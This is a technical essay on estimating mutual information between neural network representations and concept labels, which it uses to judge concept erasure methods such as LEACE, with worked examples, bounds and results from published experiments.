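# Estimating the mutual information between neural representations and concept labels

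## What does mutual information say about a representation and a label?

Concept erasure methods edit a neural network's internal representations to remove information about one property of the input, such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech. Mutual information measures how strongly two variables depend on each other. It is a natural measure of how much information about the property remains after erasure, because it equals zero exactly when the edited representation and the property are independent.

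A neural network computes a vector of numbers, called activations, at each layer. The vector X at a given layer is the network's representation of the input, and it has d dimensions. In the base version of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, d is 768. The concept label Z is a discrete variable that indicates which of K classes the input belongs to. K is 2 for a binary attribute and 18 for a coarse set of part-of-speech tags. An erasure is a function r of the representation, fitted on labelled examples. Ideally, r(X) can't be used to predict Z but keeps all other information about the input.

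One use is fairness. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives the example of an organisation that builds a résumé screening system and wants the candidate's gender to have no effect on hiring. Another is privacy. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, consider a hospital that shares representations of chest radiographs instead of the images, so that others can detect a collapsed lung. The recipient may also be able to tell from these vectors whether the patient had a chest tube, and so learn about past invasive treatment that they had no legitimate reason to know about.

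Interpretability researchers erase concepts to see what a model does without them. In *LEACE* (2023), deleting linear part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. The comparison suggests that the model relies heavily on part of speech.

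If the erasure is incomplete, the recipient can still infer the chest tube, and the experimenter underestimates how much the model needed the concept. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) note in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that erasure is supposed to protect against all adversaries, but existing methods remain vulnerable to nonlinear ones.

### Entropy and mutual information

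Start with the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representation. If class k has probability p_k, the entropy of the label is

H(Z) = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Dividing by ln 2 ≈ 0.693 converts nats to bits. A balanced binary label has an entropy of 0.693 nats, or one bit. A label that splits 90 to 10 has only 0.325 nats (0.47 bits), since always guessing the more common class is right nine times in ten. For K classes, the entropy is highest when all classes are equally common, where it equals ln K.

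Now let someone see the representation x of one particular input. The class probabilities shift to P(Z = k | X = x), and these have an entropy of their own. Its average over all inputs is the conditional entropy H(Z|X), the uncertainty that remains. Mutual information is the difference:

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

Suppose a binary label is balanced, and seeing the representation always makes one of its two values 90% likely. Uncertainty about the label falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed mutual information as the proper target of probing in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Probing means training a classifier on representations to find out which linguistic properties they encode.

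Equivalently, mutual information is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the true joint distribution of X and Z from the joint distribution they would have if they were independent. To compute it, take the ratio of each pair's probability under the true distribution to its probability under independence, and average the logarithm of that ratio over pairs drawn from the true distribution. Mutual information is zero if and only if X and Z are independent (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*). Correlation lacks this property, because two variables can be uncorrelated and still dependent.

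This is why several definitions of complete erasure amount to the equation I(r(X);Z) = 0. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* uses this equation directly. *MUtE* (2026) equivalently requires the representations of every class to follow the same distribution after erasure. A function that maps every input to the same constant vector meets this requirement but is useless, so both papers also require the eraser to keep as much other information as possible. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) includes this in its definition of perfect nonlinear guardedness, which requires the representation to be independent of the concept and to keep as much information about X as that independence allows.

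*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* proves that, when a representation X takes finitely many values, a version with the concept Z perfectly erased retains at most H(X|Z) bits of information about X. Since H(X|Z) = H(X) − I(X;Z), perfect erasure removes at least I(X;Z) bits, which is the amount of information X contained about the concept.

Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, argues for measuring the strength of a dependence instead of only testing for independence. With enough data, an independence test returns an arbitrarily small p-value for a dependence that is real but negligible, whereas estimated mutual information converges to the strength of the dependence. Mutual information also responds to any difference between the classes, whether in their means, variances or higher moments.

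### The same quantity as a distance between classes

For a discrete label there is another way to write mutual information, and it is often the easier one to picture. Let P_k be the distribution of the representations in class k, and let M = Σ p_k P_k be the mixture of all classes, which is just the distribution of X. Then

I(X;Z) = Σ p_k KL(P_k ‖ M).

The mutual information between a representation and a label is the sum of each class's KL divergence from the mixture, weighted by the class's share. This sum is the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the class distributions, an identity stated in *Nonextensive Generalizations of the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Martins, Aguiar and Figueiredo, 2008). Mutual information therefore measures how far apart the class distributions lie. If they coincide, each equals the mixture and every term is zero.

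This form also shows that the information cannot exceed H(Z). The mixture contains class k with weight p_k, so the density of class k is at most 1/p_k times that of the mixture, and its KL divergence from the mixture is at most ln(1/p_k). The weighted sum of these bounds is H(Z). The information reaches H(Z) only when the classes do not overlap, so that every representation determines the label. For a balanced binary label, the information therefore ranges from 0 to 1 bit. *Comparing cosmic web classifiers using information theory* (2016) uses the same fact to derive the range of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is a mutual information.

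Any leftover mutual information should be judged against its maximum, the entropy of the label. A residue of 0.2 bits is a fifth of the entropy of a balanced binary label, but less than a twentieth of the 4.17 bits for 18 equally frequent tags.

### What processing does to information

Two facts about mutual information do much of the work in arguments about erasure. The data processing inequality says that no function g of the representation can contain more information about the label than the representation itself:

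I(g(X);Z) ≤ I(X;Z).

This bound applies to an erased representation. Every classifier, later network layer and attack computes some function of r(X), so none of them can extract more information about Z than I(r(X);Z). If I(r(X);Z) is zero, they all fail, including any not yet invented, which no list of failed attacks could guarantee.

The other fact is that invertible maps preserve mutual information exactly, because the inequality applies in both directions when one can recover X from g(X). Rotating a representation, rescaling its coordinates or smoothly bending it in a reversible way therefore removes no information about the label, and only an irreversible edit can.

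The inequality holds only if the eraser uses X alone. Some erasers also use the label of each input they edit. *LEACE* derives one that subtracts from each representation the part predicted by a linear regression on the label. Such an edit can increase the mutual information. For example, a one-dimensional representation might take the values 0 and 1, with 1 slightly more frequent in one class (60% against 50%). Subtracting the regression's prediction shifts that class down by 0.1 relative to the other. The two classes then have the same mean but share no values, so the mutual information rises from near zero to its maximum.

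### Linear erasure and LEACE

Full independence is hard to achieve, and much of the field has settled for less. Linear erasure aims to defeat only linear predictors, those that compute a score b + Wx for each class from a weight matrix W and a constant b. If no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss function, X linearly guards Z. The central result of *LEACE* is that the following conditions are equivalent:

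- No linear predictor of Z improves on a constant guess.
- All classes have the same mean representation.
- Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with the indicator variable of every class.

The proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the average score of that class. The average score depends on X only through the class mean. If all the class means are equal, so are the average scores, and some constant guess does at least as well as the linear predictor. For the converse, suppose that a constant guess is optimal under the cross-entropy loss. Then the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at W = 0. For class i, this derivative is proportional to the difference between the mean of class i and the mean of all the other inputs, so these two means are equal. Covariance enters because the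 covariance of a coordinate with the indicator of class j is P(Z = j) times the difference between the coordinate's mean in class j and its overall mean.

An affine eraser r(x) = Px + b succeeds, then, if the matrix P sends every direction of covariance with the label to zero. Many matrices do so, among them the zero matrix. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that moves the representations as little as possible in mean square. It works in three steps:

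1. Whiten: transform the representations linearly so that they have the same variance in every direction and no correlations.
2. Project: delete the directions that still covary with the label.
3. Unwhiten: undo the transformation of the first step.

The projection deletes at most K − 1 directions for a label with K classes, so at most one for a binary label. On BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags, LEACE lowered the rank of the representation by 17. An older method, which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the directions it uses, lowered the rank by 360 and still left the tags more predictable than they should have been.

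A toy example in *LEACE* shows why the method uses whitening. Let the first coordinate X₁ and the label Z be independent fair coins with values +1 and −1, and let the second coordinate be X₂ = X₁ + Z. Only X₂ covaries with the label. Setting X₂ to zero removes all information about the label, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces X₂ with its best reconstruction from X₁, which is X₁ itself. This also removes all information about the label, but the mean squared change is only 1.

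The method also works as intended on real data. After LEACE, logistic regression could predict gender from BERT representations of short biographies no better than chance, while the accuracy of predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

He and colleagues point out two limits of the guarantee. The means come from the data used to fit the eraser, so the guarantee holds for that sample but may not hold for new inputs. The guarantee also concerns average losses, so a linear score may still rank the classes better than chance. For example, suppose a score is always 0 in one class, and in the other is −1 with probability 3/4 and +3 with probability 1/4. Both classes have a mean score of 0, but if we draw one input from each, the input from the constant class has the higher score 75% of the time.

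### V-information

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, which can make it a strange measure of how useful a representation is. Pimentel and colleagues point out that, by this measure, BERT's computation adds nothing to the raw text. Different sentences almost surely get different representations, so in principle each sentence can be recovered from its representation. Because invertible maps don't change mutual information, the representation contains exactly as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself.

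Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, therefore restrict the observer to a chosen family V of predictors, for instance all linear classifiers with probabilities as outputs. Write H_V(Z|X) for the lowest expected cross-entropy loss that a member of V can reach when it predicts Z from X, and H_V(Z) for the lowest loss without X. The V-information is

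I_V(X→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|X).

The family V must allow its predictors to ignore the input, so that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information. If V is smaller but still contains all constant guesses, V-information is a lower bound on mutual information, because a restricted predictor cannot do better than the best one. So if any classifier has a cross-entropy loss below H(Z) over the whole population of inputs, the mutual information between X and Z is at least the difference.

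V-information does not satisfy the data processing inequality, because computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has as much mutual information with a label as the plain text does, though a language-processing model could use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) found a corresponding weakness in linear erasure. They place four clusters of points in the four quadrants of a plane and assign concept labels by quadrant so that no linear classifier can predict the label. A four-class linear classifier trained for another task can still output the quadrant, which determines the label.

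LEACE reduces the V-information for linear predictors to zero on the data used to fit it. Another linear classifier is therefore a poor test of erasure on those data, because it is mathematically certain to fail. As He and colleagues observe, that failure is no evidence about leakage on new data. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a worrying case in which a representation encodes a label in a highly nonlinear form, and so has high mutual information with the label but low usable information. Whether that counts as a failed erasure depends on how the representation will be used. If its only use is as input to a fixed linear layer with a yes-or-no output, V-information may be the right measure. When the data will be released to others, anything weaker than mutual information is hard to defend, since the recipient chooses the classifier.

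V-information does have a practical advantage over mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that for a sufficiently simple family of predictors, its estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, even in high dimensions, whereas mutual information has no such general guarantee.

### A running example with a known answer

Judging an estimate of mutual information requires a case where the true value is known. Let Z be a balanced binary label, and let each class follow a 768-dimensional Gaussian distribution with identity covariance. The two class means are 3 apart along a single direction.

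Only the direction through both means carries information about the label. Rotating the space leaves the mutual information unchanged, so we can align the first axis with that direction. The other 767 coordinates are then noise, independent of the label and of the first coordinate. This leaves a one-dimensional problem with two bell curves of standard deviation 1, centred at −1.5 and +1.5.

The best classifier assigns each point to the class whose mean is closer. *Pivotal Estimation of Linear Discriminant Analysis in High Dimensions* (2023) gives the lowest possible error rate (the Bayes error) for two balanced Gaussian classes with a common covariance as Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and Δ is the distance between the means in units of the noise. Here Δ = 3, so the error rate is Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%, and the best classifier is right 93.3% of the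 time.

How certain it can be varies a lot from point to point. At a distance t from the midpoint, the odds in favour of the nearer class are e^(3t) to 1. At the centre of a cloud that is about 90 to 1, but at t = 0.2 it is less than 2 to 1. Mutual information averages over all of this. Standard inequalities between error rate and information confine it to between 0.65 and 0.87 bits. The exact value follows from a formula in Guo, Shamai and Verdú, in *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels*, for a signal of +1 or −1 in Gaussian noise:

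I = s − E[ln cosh(s − √s · N)],

where N is a standard normal variable and s is the signal-to-noise ratio, here 1.5² = 2.25. Numerically this comes to about 0.53 nats, or 0.76 bits.

The true class probabilities in this example have exactly the form that logistic regression assumes, so a linear classifier can use all of the mutual information, and the V-information for linear predictors is also 0.76 bits. Given the true means and covariances, LEACE deletes the one direction in which the classes differ and leaves 767 dimensions of noise. This linear erasure reduces the mutual information from 0.76 bits to zero because the two classes differ only in their means.

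## Why can linear erasure leave mutual information almost unchanged?

LEACE removes all the information in the running example, but it guarantees only that the classes will have equal means. Any other difference between the classes can remain, and sometimes the mutual information does not fall at all.

In the simplest case, the representation has two coordinates, X₁ and X₂, which are independent fair signs (+1 or −1), and the label Z is their product. The class Z = +1 contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the class Z = −1 contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so no linear predictor can beat a constant guess even before erasure. LEACE makes the smallest edit that ensures this, so it leaves the representation unchanged. The mutual information between the representation and Z is one bit before and after, because multiplying the two coordinates still gives the label.

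### Deleting a direction without losing information

A linear eraser can also delete the direction that made the label linearly readable without losing any information about the label. Suppose four equally likely points lie in a plane, with (0, 0) and (2, 0) in class A and (1, 1) and (2, 3) in class B. A horizontal line separates the classes, so a linear classifier can predict the label perfectly. The class means are (1, 0) and (1.5, 2), and LEACE deletes the direction from one to the other. This reduces each point (x, y) to the number 4x − y, up to scale and shift. Class A maps to 0 and 8, and class B to 3 and 5. Both classes now have mean 4, so linear predictors fail. But class B is still identifiable as the inner pair, so the mutual information is still one bit.

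The same thing happens for almost any finite set of points. Suppose X takes finitely many values x₁, …, x_N and an eraser deletes one direction u. It sends two points to the same place only if the difference between them is a multiple of u. There are at most N(N − 1)/2 directions between pairs of points. In two or more dimensions, a direction drawn at random from a continuous distribution misses all of them with probability one. The eraser is then injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same output. One can therefore invert it on these points, and since invertible maps preserve mutual information,

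I(r(X);Z) = I(X;Z).

However, LEACE doesn't choose its direction at random. He and colleagues note that, for a binary label, the only direction LEACE maps to zero is the difference between the class means. This difference comes from the labelled data, and it can coincide exactly with differences between individual points. This happens in the toy example from *LEACE* in which X₂ = X₁ + Z. The possible representations are (1, 2) and (−1, 0) in one class and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) in the other. The class means differ only in the second coordinate, and the same is true of the pair (1, 2) and (1, 0) and the pair (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). LEACE therefore merges the two points in each pair, which removes the whole bit of mutual information.

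LEACE removes all the mutual information if the concept shifts every representation by the same vector v and everything else about the input is independent of the label. Each input then has an equally likely counterpart in the other class, offset by v. The class means also differ by v, so LEACE maps each input and its counterpart to the same point. If the shift varies even slightly from input to input, LEACE may map them to nearby but distinct points, and the mutual information may formally stay at its full value.

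Any difference between two points, however small, counts fully toward mutual information. Suppose a representation consists of two whole numbers a and b between 0 and 1,000, and an eraser leaves only a + b√2. Because √2 is irrational, no two pairs give the same result, and four decimal places are enough to recover both numbers. After rounding to the nearest whole number, about a million pairs share about 2,400 values, so the original numbers can no longer be recovered. The injectivity argument can therefore be correct even when a little noise would destroy the remaining information.

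The argument also fails when the data fill the space. In the running example, the Gaussian classes have points in every direction from any given point, so deleting any direction merges some of them. Deleting a random direction still removes almost no information about the label, but that is because a random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the class means. The distance between the means typically falls only from 3 to about 2.998.

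Real representations may lie between these extremes, on a curved surface (a manifold) with m dimensions inside the d-dimensional space. Specifying a pair of points on the manifold takes 2m numbers, so the directions between pairs form a set of at most 2m dimensions, while the set of all directions has d − 1. If the manifold is smooth and 2m is smaller than d − 1, a random direction almost surely matches no direction between two points, so deleting it is injective (no two points merge). The proof of Whitney's embedding theorem uses this argument. One can delete many random directions this way without merging any points, as long as at least 2m + 1 dimensions remain.

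*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026), which proposes a nonlinear eraser, estimates m for language model representations. For a dataset about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the estimates were between 34 and 53, while d was in the hundreds or thousands. If m is 53, then 107 dimensions are enough to keep all the information, so one could delete 661 random directions even from a 768-dimensional space without losing any. This is an idealisation, because the paper describes representations as concentrated near a manifold, and any noise around it restores the full dimension. The argument also assumes that the deleted directions are random, and LEACE's direction isn't.

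### Representations that identify their input

Injectivity is a plausible assumption for language models. When Pimentel and colleagues argued that BERT loses no information, they assumed that every word in every sentence gets a unique vector. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors, so it seemed infinitely unlikely that two words would get exactly the same one. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.

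*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar statement for decoder-only transformers, the usual architecture for generating text. With probability one over the random initial parameters, any two different prompts have different representations at their last token. This remains true after any finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes below 1.

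Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their representations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. It is not zero everywhere, because they construct one choice of parameters that separates the two prompts. Parameters drawn from a continuous distribution therefore give the two prompts different representations with probability one. This remains true after training because a gradient step cannot move a continuous distribution of parameters onto a set of volume zero.

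One can still build a model with collisions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also treats parameters and activations as real numbers, but in practice they have finite precision, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. Even so, the experiments agree with the theorem. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two prompts' representations was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last. Storing the weights with 4 bits each produced no collisions either.

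They also recovered the text with an algorithm that takes the representations of all tokens at one layer and works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. It reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small without error, in an average of 28 seconds each. It tolerates noise smaller than half the distance between the vectors of the two closest candidates.

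If the model is injective and the eraser merges no two prompts, the erased representation still identifies the prompt. If the text also determines the label, the mutual information stays at its maximum, H(Z), after erasure. The theorem does not cover the eraser, because the direction it removes depends on the model's own representations. But LEACE merges two prompts only if their vectors differ by an exact multiple of the difference between the class means, which is unlikely unless something in the model enforces it.

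This conclusion would hold even if someone had assigned the labels by flipping a coin for each prompt. Once the labels are fixed, the prompt determines the label and the mutual information is H(Z), yet nobody could predict the label of a prompt they had not seen. Injectivity implies only that an observer who could recognise every prompt could look up its label, not that there is any pattern to learn.

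Finite samples have the same problem. If we draw n points from the running example and delete the true direction between the means, no information about the label remains in the population, but the n points are still distinct. If we treated the sample as the whole population, we would therefore calculate the mutual information as the full entropy of the sample's labels, about one bit.

### Encryption and usable information

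*Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) points out that encrypting a set of texts lowers their V-information about a label but leaves their mutual information unchanged, because the two quantities allow different predictors. If f predicts the label from the plain text, then "decrypt, then apply f" predicts it equally well from the encrypted text. The set of all possible predictors contains this combination, so the lowest achievable loss does not change, and neither does the mutual information. A restricted family V, such as ordinary text classifiers, usually doesn't contain it, so the lowest loss within V rises and the V-information falls by the same amount. Xu and colleagues give the example of RSA encryption, where an observer who has only the public key could compute the plain text from the encrypted text, given unlimited time.

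LEACE has the same effect on the four points in the plane. Before erasure, a line separates the classes, so the V-information for linear predictors is one bit. Erasure reduces it to zero but leaves the mutual information at one bit. If V also contains predictors that use the squared distance from 4, the V-information is still one bit after erasure.

Since Z = X₁X₂, we also have X₂ = X₁Z, so we can regard X₁ as a random key and X₂ as the label encrypted with that key. This is a one-time pad, which nobody can break without the key. But the representation contains both the key and the encrypted label, so a single multiplication recovers the label, and linear predictors fail only because they cannot compute that product.

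### What nonlinear predictors recover after LEACE

The information that survives LEACE in real models could be as hard to extract as an RSA-encrypted message or as easy as a product of two signs. Researchers have tested this by training small neural networks, usually multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), to predict the label from erased representations.

He and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with binary attributes such as smiling. They studied four image models with 768-dimensional representations and 85 pairs of attributes, each pairing a permitted task with a sensitive attribute to erase. They fitted LEACE on one group of people, trained the attackers on the erased representations of a second group and tested them on a third. They measured the attackers' performance by AUROC, the probability that a random image with the attribute gets a higher score than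 a random image without it, which is 0.5 at chance.

A linear classifier trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE scored exactly 0.5, as the theory requires. On new people, linear classifiers averaged 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the image model, and MLPs averaged 0.863 to 0.903. He and colleagues also compared images with the same task label, so that the attackers could not use the correlation between the two attributes. The attackers still kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the advantage over chance they had before erasure. This suggests that LEACE barely affected what a nonlinear attacker could learn, although these percentages are not shares of mutual information.

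LEACE had a larger effect on the chest radiographs. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the AUROC for detecting a chest tube fell from 0.870 to 0.771 for the best available attacker, and from 0.822 to 0.606 for logistic regression. By this measure, LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear attacker's advantage over chance, but about a quarter of the best attacker's.

Avitan and colleagues ran a similar test on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They took representations from the middle layer and erased one of three concepts: the gender of the person in a short biography, whether a response was safe, or sycophancy. For each combination of model and concept, they used 7,200 examples to fit LEACE and train an MLP with 128 hidden units, and 2,400 examples to test the MLP.

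| Concept | Constant guess (mean) | MLP after LEACE (mean of 13 models) | MLP after LEACE (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 88.9% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 83.7% (Llama 3.2 3B) |
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 92.0% (Mistral 7B) |

A classifier's accuracy gives a lower bound on the mutual information. With an error rate of 8%, the remaining uncertainty about a binary label is at most 0.40 bits. The sycophancy label in Mistral 7B has an entropy of 0.99 bits, so at least 0.59 bits remained after LEACE, subject to sampling error in the test set.

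In five of the 39 combinations of model and concept, the MLP did no better than a constant guess, but this is only weak evidence that the information was gone. For gender in Gemma 3 12B, the MLP scored 53.9% after LEACE, the same as a constant guess. When Avitan and colleagues deleted two more directions from the same representations, a new MLP scored 60.6%. Deleting directions cannot add information, so the label must have been at least as predictable before, and the earlier MLP had failed to learn it.

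In most of these experiments, a small network trained on a few thousand labelled examples could recover the concept. The information that survives LEACE is therefore mostly practical to extract, unlike the contents of an RSA-encrypted message. This requires labelled examples of erased representations, but a hospital that receives such data may well have them for its own patients.

### Is usable information all that matters?

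One could reply that information nobody can use is harmless, so mutual information is the wrong measure. *LEACE* argues similarly that if no predictor in V can do better than a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, at least if V is expressive enough relative to the model.

The reply has some force, because if all the maps involved are injective, the text, every layer of the model and the erased representation have the same mutual information with the label. Mutual information then can't distinguish a good eraser from a useless one. This is why Pimentel and colleagues wanted future work to focus on how easily one can extract information. Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, which assigns each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's representations contain at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's, because they identify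 the word. But classifiers trained on BERT extracted more than those trained on fastText in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they extracted 0.13 bits less.

Correlations between concepts are another reason to doubt that zero mutual information is always the right goal. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner, Svete and colleagues describe a hypothetical language in which the verb "walk" occurs only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. One coordinate of the representation encodes grammatical number and another encodes the verb. Deleting the number coordinate still leaves 0.88 bits of mutual information, the label's entire entropy, because the verb reveals the number. Reaching zero would require deleting the verb as well, which makes sense for privacy but not for an experimenter who wants to know how the model behaves without its number feature.

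Guerner and colleagues measure information under an artificial distribution. They combine the concept part of one representation with the remaining part of another, which makes the two parts independent. By this measure, the single direction that LEACE finds for verb number contains roughly half of the language model's information about verb number.

These are good reasons to look at usable information, but they do not justify restricting V to linear predictors. *LEACE* states that V should be expressive enough relative to the model. When researchers edit a middle layer of a transformer, the linear guarantee does not cover the later layers, which are nonlinear. Even a single linear layer can be a problem. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a simplified binary classifier, which outputs one of two fixed probabilities, cannot leak a label that such classifiers cannot predict, but their example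 with four clusters shows that the result fails with more than two output classes.

Cryptography is the best precedent for ignoring unusable information. Xu and colleagues point out that secrecy against an adversary with unlimited computing power is practically impossible, so cryptographers design for adversaries with limited resources. But those adversaries may run any algorithm that finishes in a feasible time, including any neural network that someone could train. LEACE's guarantee covers far fewer algorithms and excludes even the MLP with 128 hidden units that predicted sycophancy in Mistral 7B with 92% accuracy.

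## How much of the remaining information do means and covariances reveal?

*LEACE* proves that linear predictors fail exactly when the class means are equal, whatever the covariances are. A mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian distribution, so if each class is Gaussian, all the information that survives LEACE comes from differences between the class covariances, and a short formula bounds that information.

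The covariance matrix of a representation contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. Suppose two classes have equal means. Let S1 be the covariance matrix of the class that makes up a fraction p of the examples, let S0 be that of the other class, and let D = S1 − S0. Because the means are equal, the covariance matrix of all representations together is S = pS1 + (1−p)S0.

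### An upper bound for Gaussian classes

Mutual information equals h(X) − h(X|Z), where h is the differential entropy, the average of minus the log density. A Gaussian with covariance matrix S has entropy ½ ln det(2πe S). The determinant measures the volume over which the distribution spreads. This gives h(X|Z) exactly, but X follows a mixture of two Gaussians, whose entropy has no such formula. However, a Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with the same covariance, so h(X) is at most ½ ln det(2πe S). The constants cancel, which leaves

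I(X;Z) ≤ J = ½[ln det S − p ln det S1 − (1−p) ln det S0].

When the covariances differ only slightly, J has a simpler form. Since S1 = S + (1−p)D and S0 = S − pD, we can expand both log-determinants around S, using

ln det(S + E) ≈ ln det S + tr(S⁻¹E) − ½ tr[(S⁻¹E)²].

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first-order terms cancel, and the second-order terms add up to

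J ≈ p(1−p)/4 · tr[(S⁻¹D)²].

The trace in this expression is a sum over d directions. Each direction contributes the square of the difference between the class variances, relative to the overall variance. Many small differences can therefore add up. If two balanced classes differ in variance by 10% in each of 768 independent coordinates, J is 0.48 nats, more than two thirds of the maximum of 0.693.

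The difference is larger if one coordinate has variance 1 in one class and 4 in the other, with p = ½. The overall variance is then 2.5, so J = ½[ln 2.5 − ½ ln 4] = 0.112 nats. Numerical integration gives a true value of 0.093 nats. The small-difference form gives 0.090 nats, which is a good approximation here but is below the true value, so this form is not an upper bound.

Each additional independent coordinate with the same variances adds 0.112 nats to J. Six coordinates give 0.669 nats and seven give 0.781, which is more than the label's entropy H(Z) of one bit (0.693 nats). The information can't exceed H(Z), so the bound is useless from the seventh coordinate on. The mixture no longer resembles a single Gaussian, so J greatly overstates its entropy.

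After LEACE, the deleted direction has zero variance, so all three determinants are zero. One therefore has to compute J in the remaining dimensions, which number 767 for a binary label and d = 768.

### Classes that are not Gaussian

For other distributions, J is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the mutual information. The Gaussian formula gives a value at least as large as h(X), which would make J an upper bound if the entropies within each class were exact. But the formula overestimates those too, and because we subtract them, J can be too high or too low depending on which error is larger.

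J can miss much of the information, as the four points in the plane from the previous section show. After LEACE, class A lies at 0 and 8 and class B at 3 and 5, with variances of 16 and 1. The representation still determines the label, so the information is 0.693 nats, but J is only 0.377 nats. J can even be zero when the representation determines the label. This happens if the representation is three independent signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is their product, because both classes then have mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance.

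In *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016) try to make the error one-sided. They replace each value of a coordinate by its rank in the sample and convert the ranks to values of a standard normal distribution. This map is increasing, so it preserves the mutual information. Since X is now Gaussian overall, the formula gives the correct h(X) and overstates only the entropy within the classes, so the result is a lower bound on the mutual information.

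That argument works for one coordinate, but with several, each coordinate can be normal without the whole vector being Gaussian. Suppose two standard normal coordinates have correlation 0.9 in one class and −0.9 in the other, and the classes are equally likely. Converting the ranks changes nothing because each coordinate is already normal, and the formula gives 0.83 nats, more than the maximum possible mutual information of 0.693 nats. So the method does not guarantee a lower bound for a 768-dimensional representation.

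### Bounds from pairwise distances

Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, avoid values above the maximum by comparing the classes with each other instead of replacing the mixture with one Gaussian. Subtracting h(X|Z) from their bounds on the entropy of a mixture gives

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln Σⱼ pⱼ e^(−B(Pᵢ,Pⱼ)) ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ −Σᵢ pᵢ ln Σⱼ pⱼ e^(−KL(Pᵢ‖Pⱼ)).

B is the Bhattacharyya distance, −ln ∫ √(Pᵢ(x)Pⱼ(x)) dx, which is zero for identical distributions and infinite for distributions that do not overlap. Both inequalities follow from versions of Jensen's inequality. The distance from a class to itself is zero, so the inner sum is at least pᵢ and neither bound can exceed H(Z).

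For Gaussians with equal means, both distances have closed forms:

B = ½[ln det((S1+S0)/2) − ½ ln det S1 − ½ ln det S0],

KL(P₁‖P₀) = ½[ln det S0 − ln det S1 + tr(S0⁻¹S1) − d].

When p = ½, B is the same expression as J. The table gives the bounds for the example with variances 1 and 4 in each coordinate. All values are in nats.

| Independent coordinates | Pairwise lower bound | Pairwise upper bound | J |
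|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.235 | 0.112 |
| 7 | 0.316 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| 20 | 0.591 | 0.692 | 2.231 |
| 50 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 5.579 |

J is the better upper bound for up to five coordinates, after which the pairwise bound is better. With 50 coordinates, the pairwise bounds show that the variances alone reveal almost the whole bit. In the running example before erasure, where the means are 3 apart, the pairwise bounds place the information between 0.41 and 0.68 nats, and the true value is 0.53.

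Kolchinsky and Tracey tested the bounds on mixtures of 100 Gaussians in up to 60 dimensions. The bounds were most accurate when the components nearly coincided or lay far apart, and less accurate in between. For nearly identical components, however, the error is small only in absolute terms. For two balanced classes with slightly different covariances, the lower bound is about half the true information and the upper bound is about twice the true information.

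The formulas also need the actual class distributions. One could model a non-Gaussian class as a mixture of Gaussians and bound its entropy in the same way. The upper bound on the information is then an upper bound on h(X) minus a lower bound on each class's entropy. This bound is valid only if the mixture describes the class correctly, which is hard to check in hundreds of dimensions.

### The bias from fitting covariances

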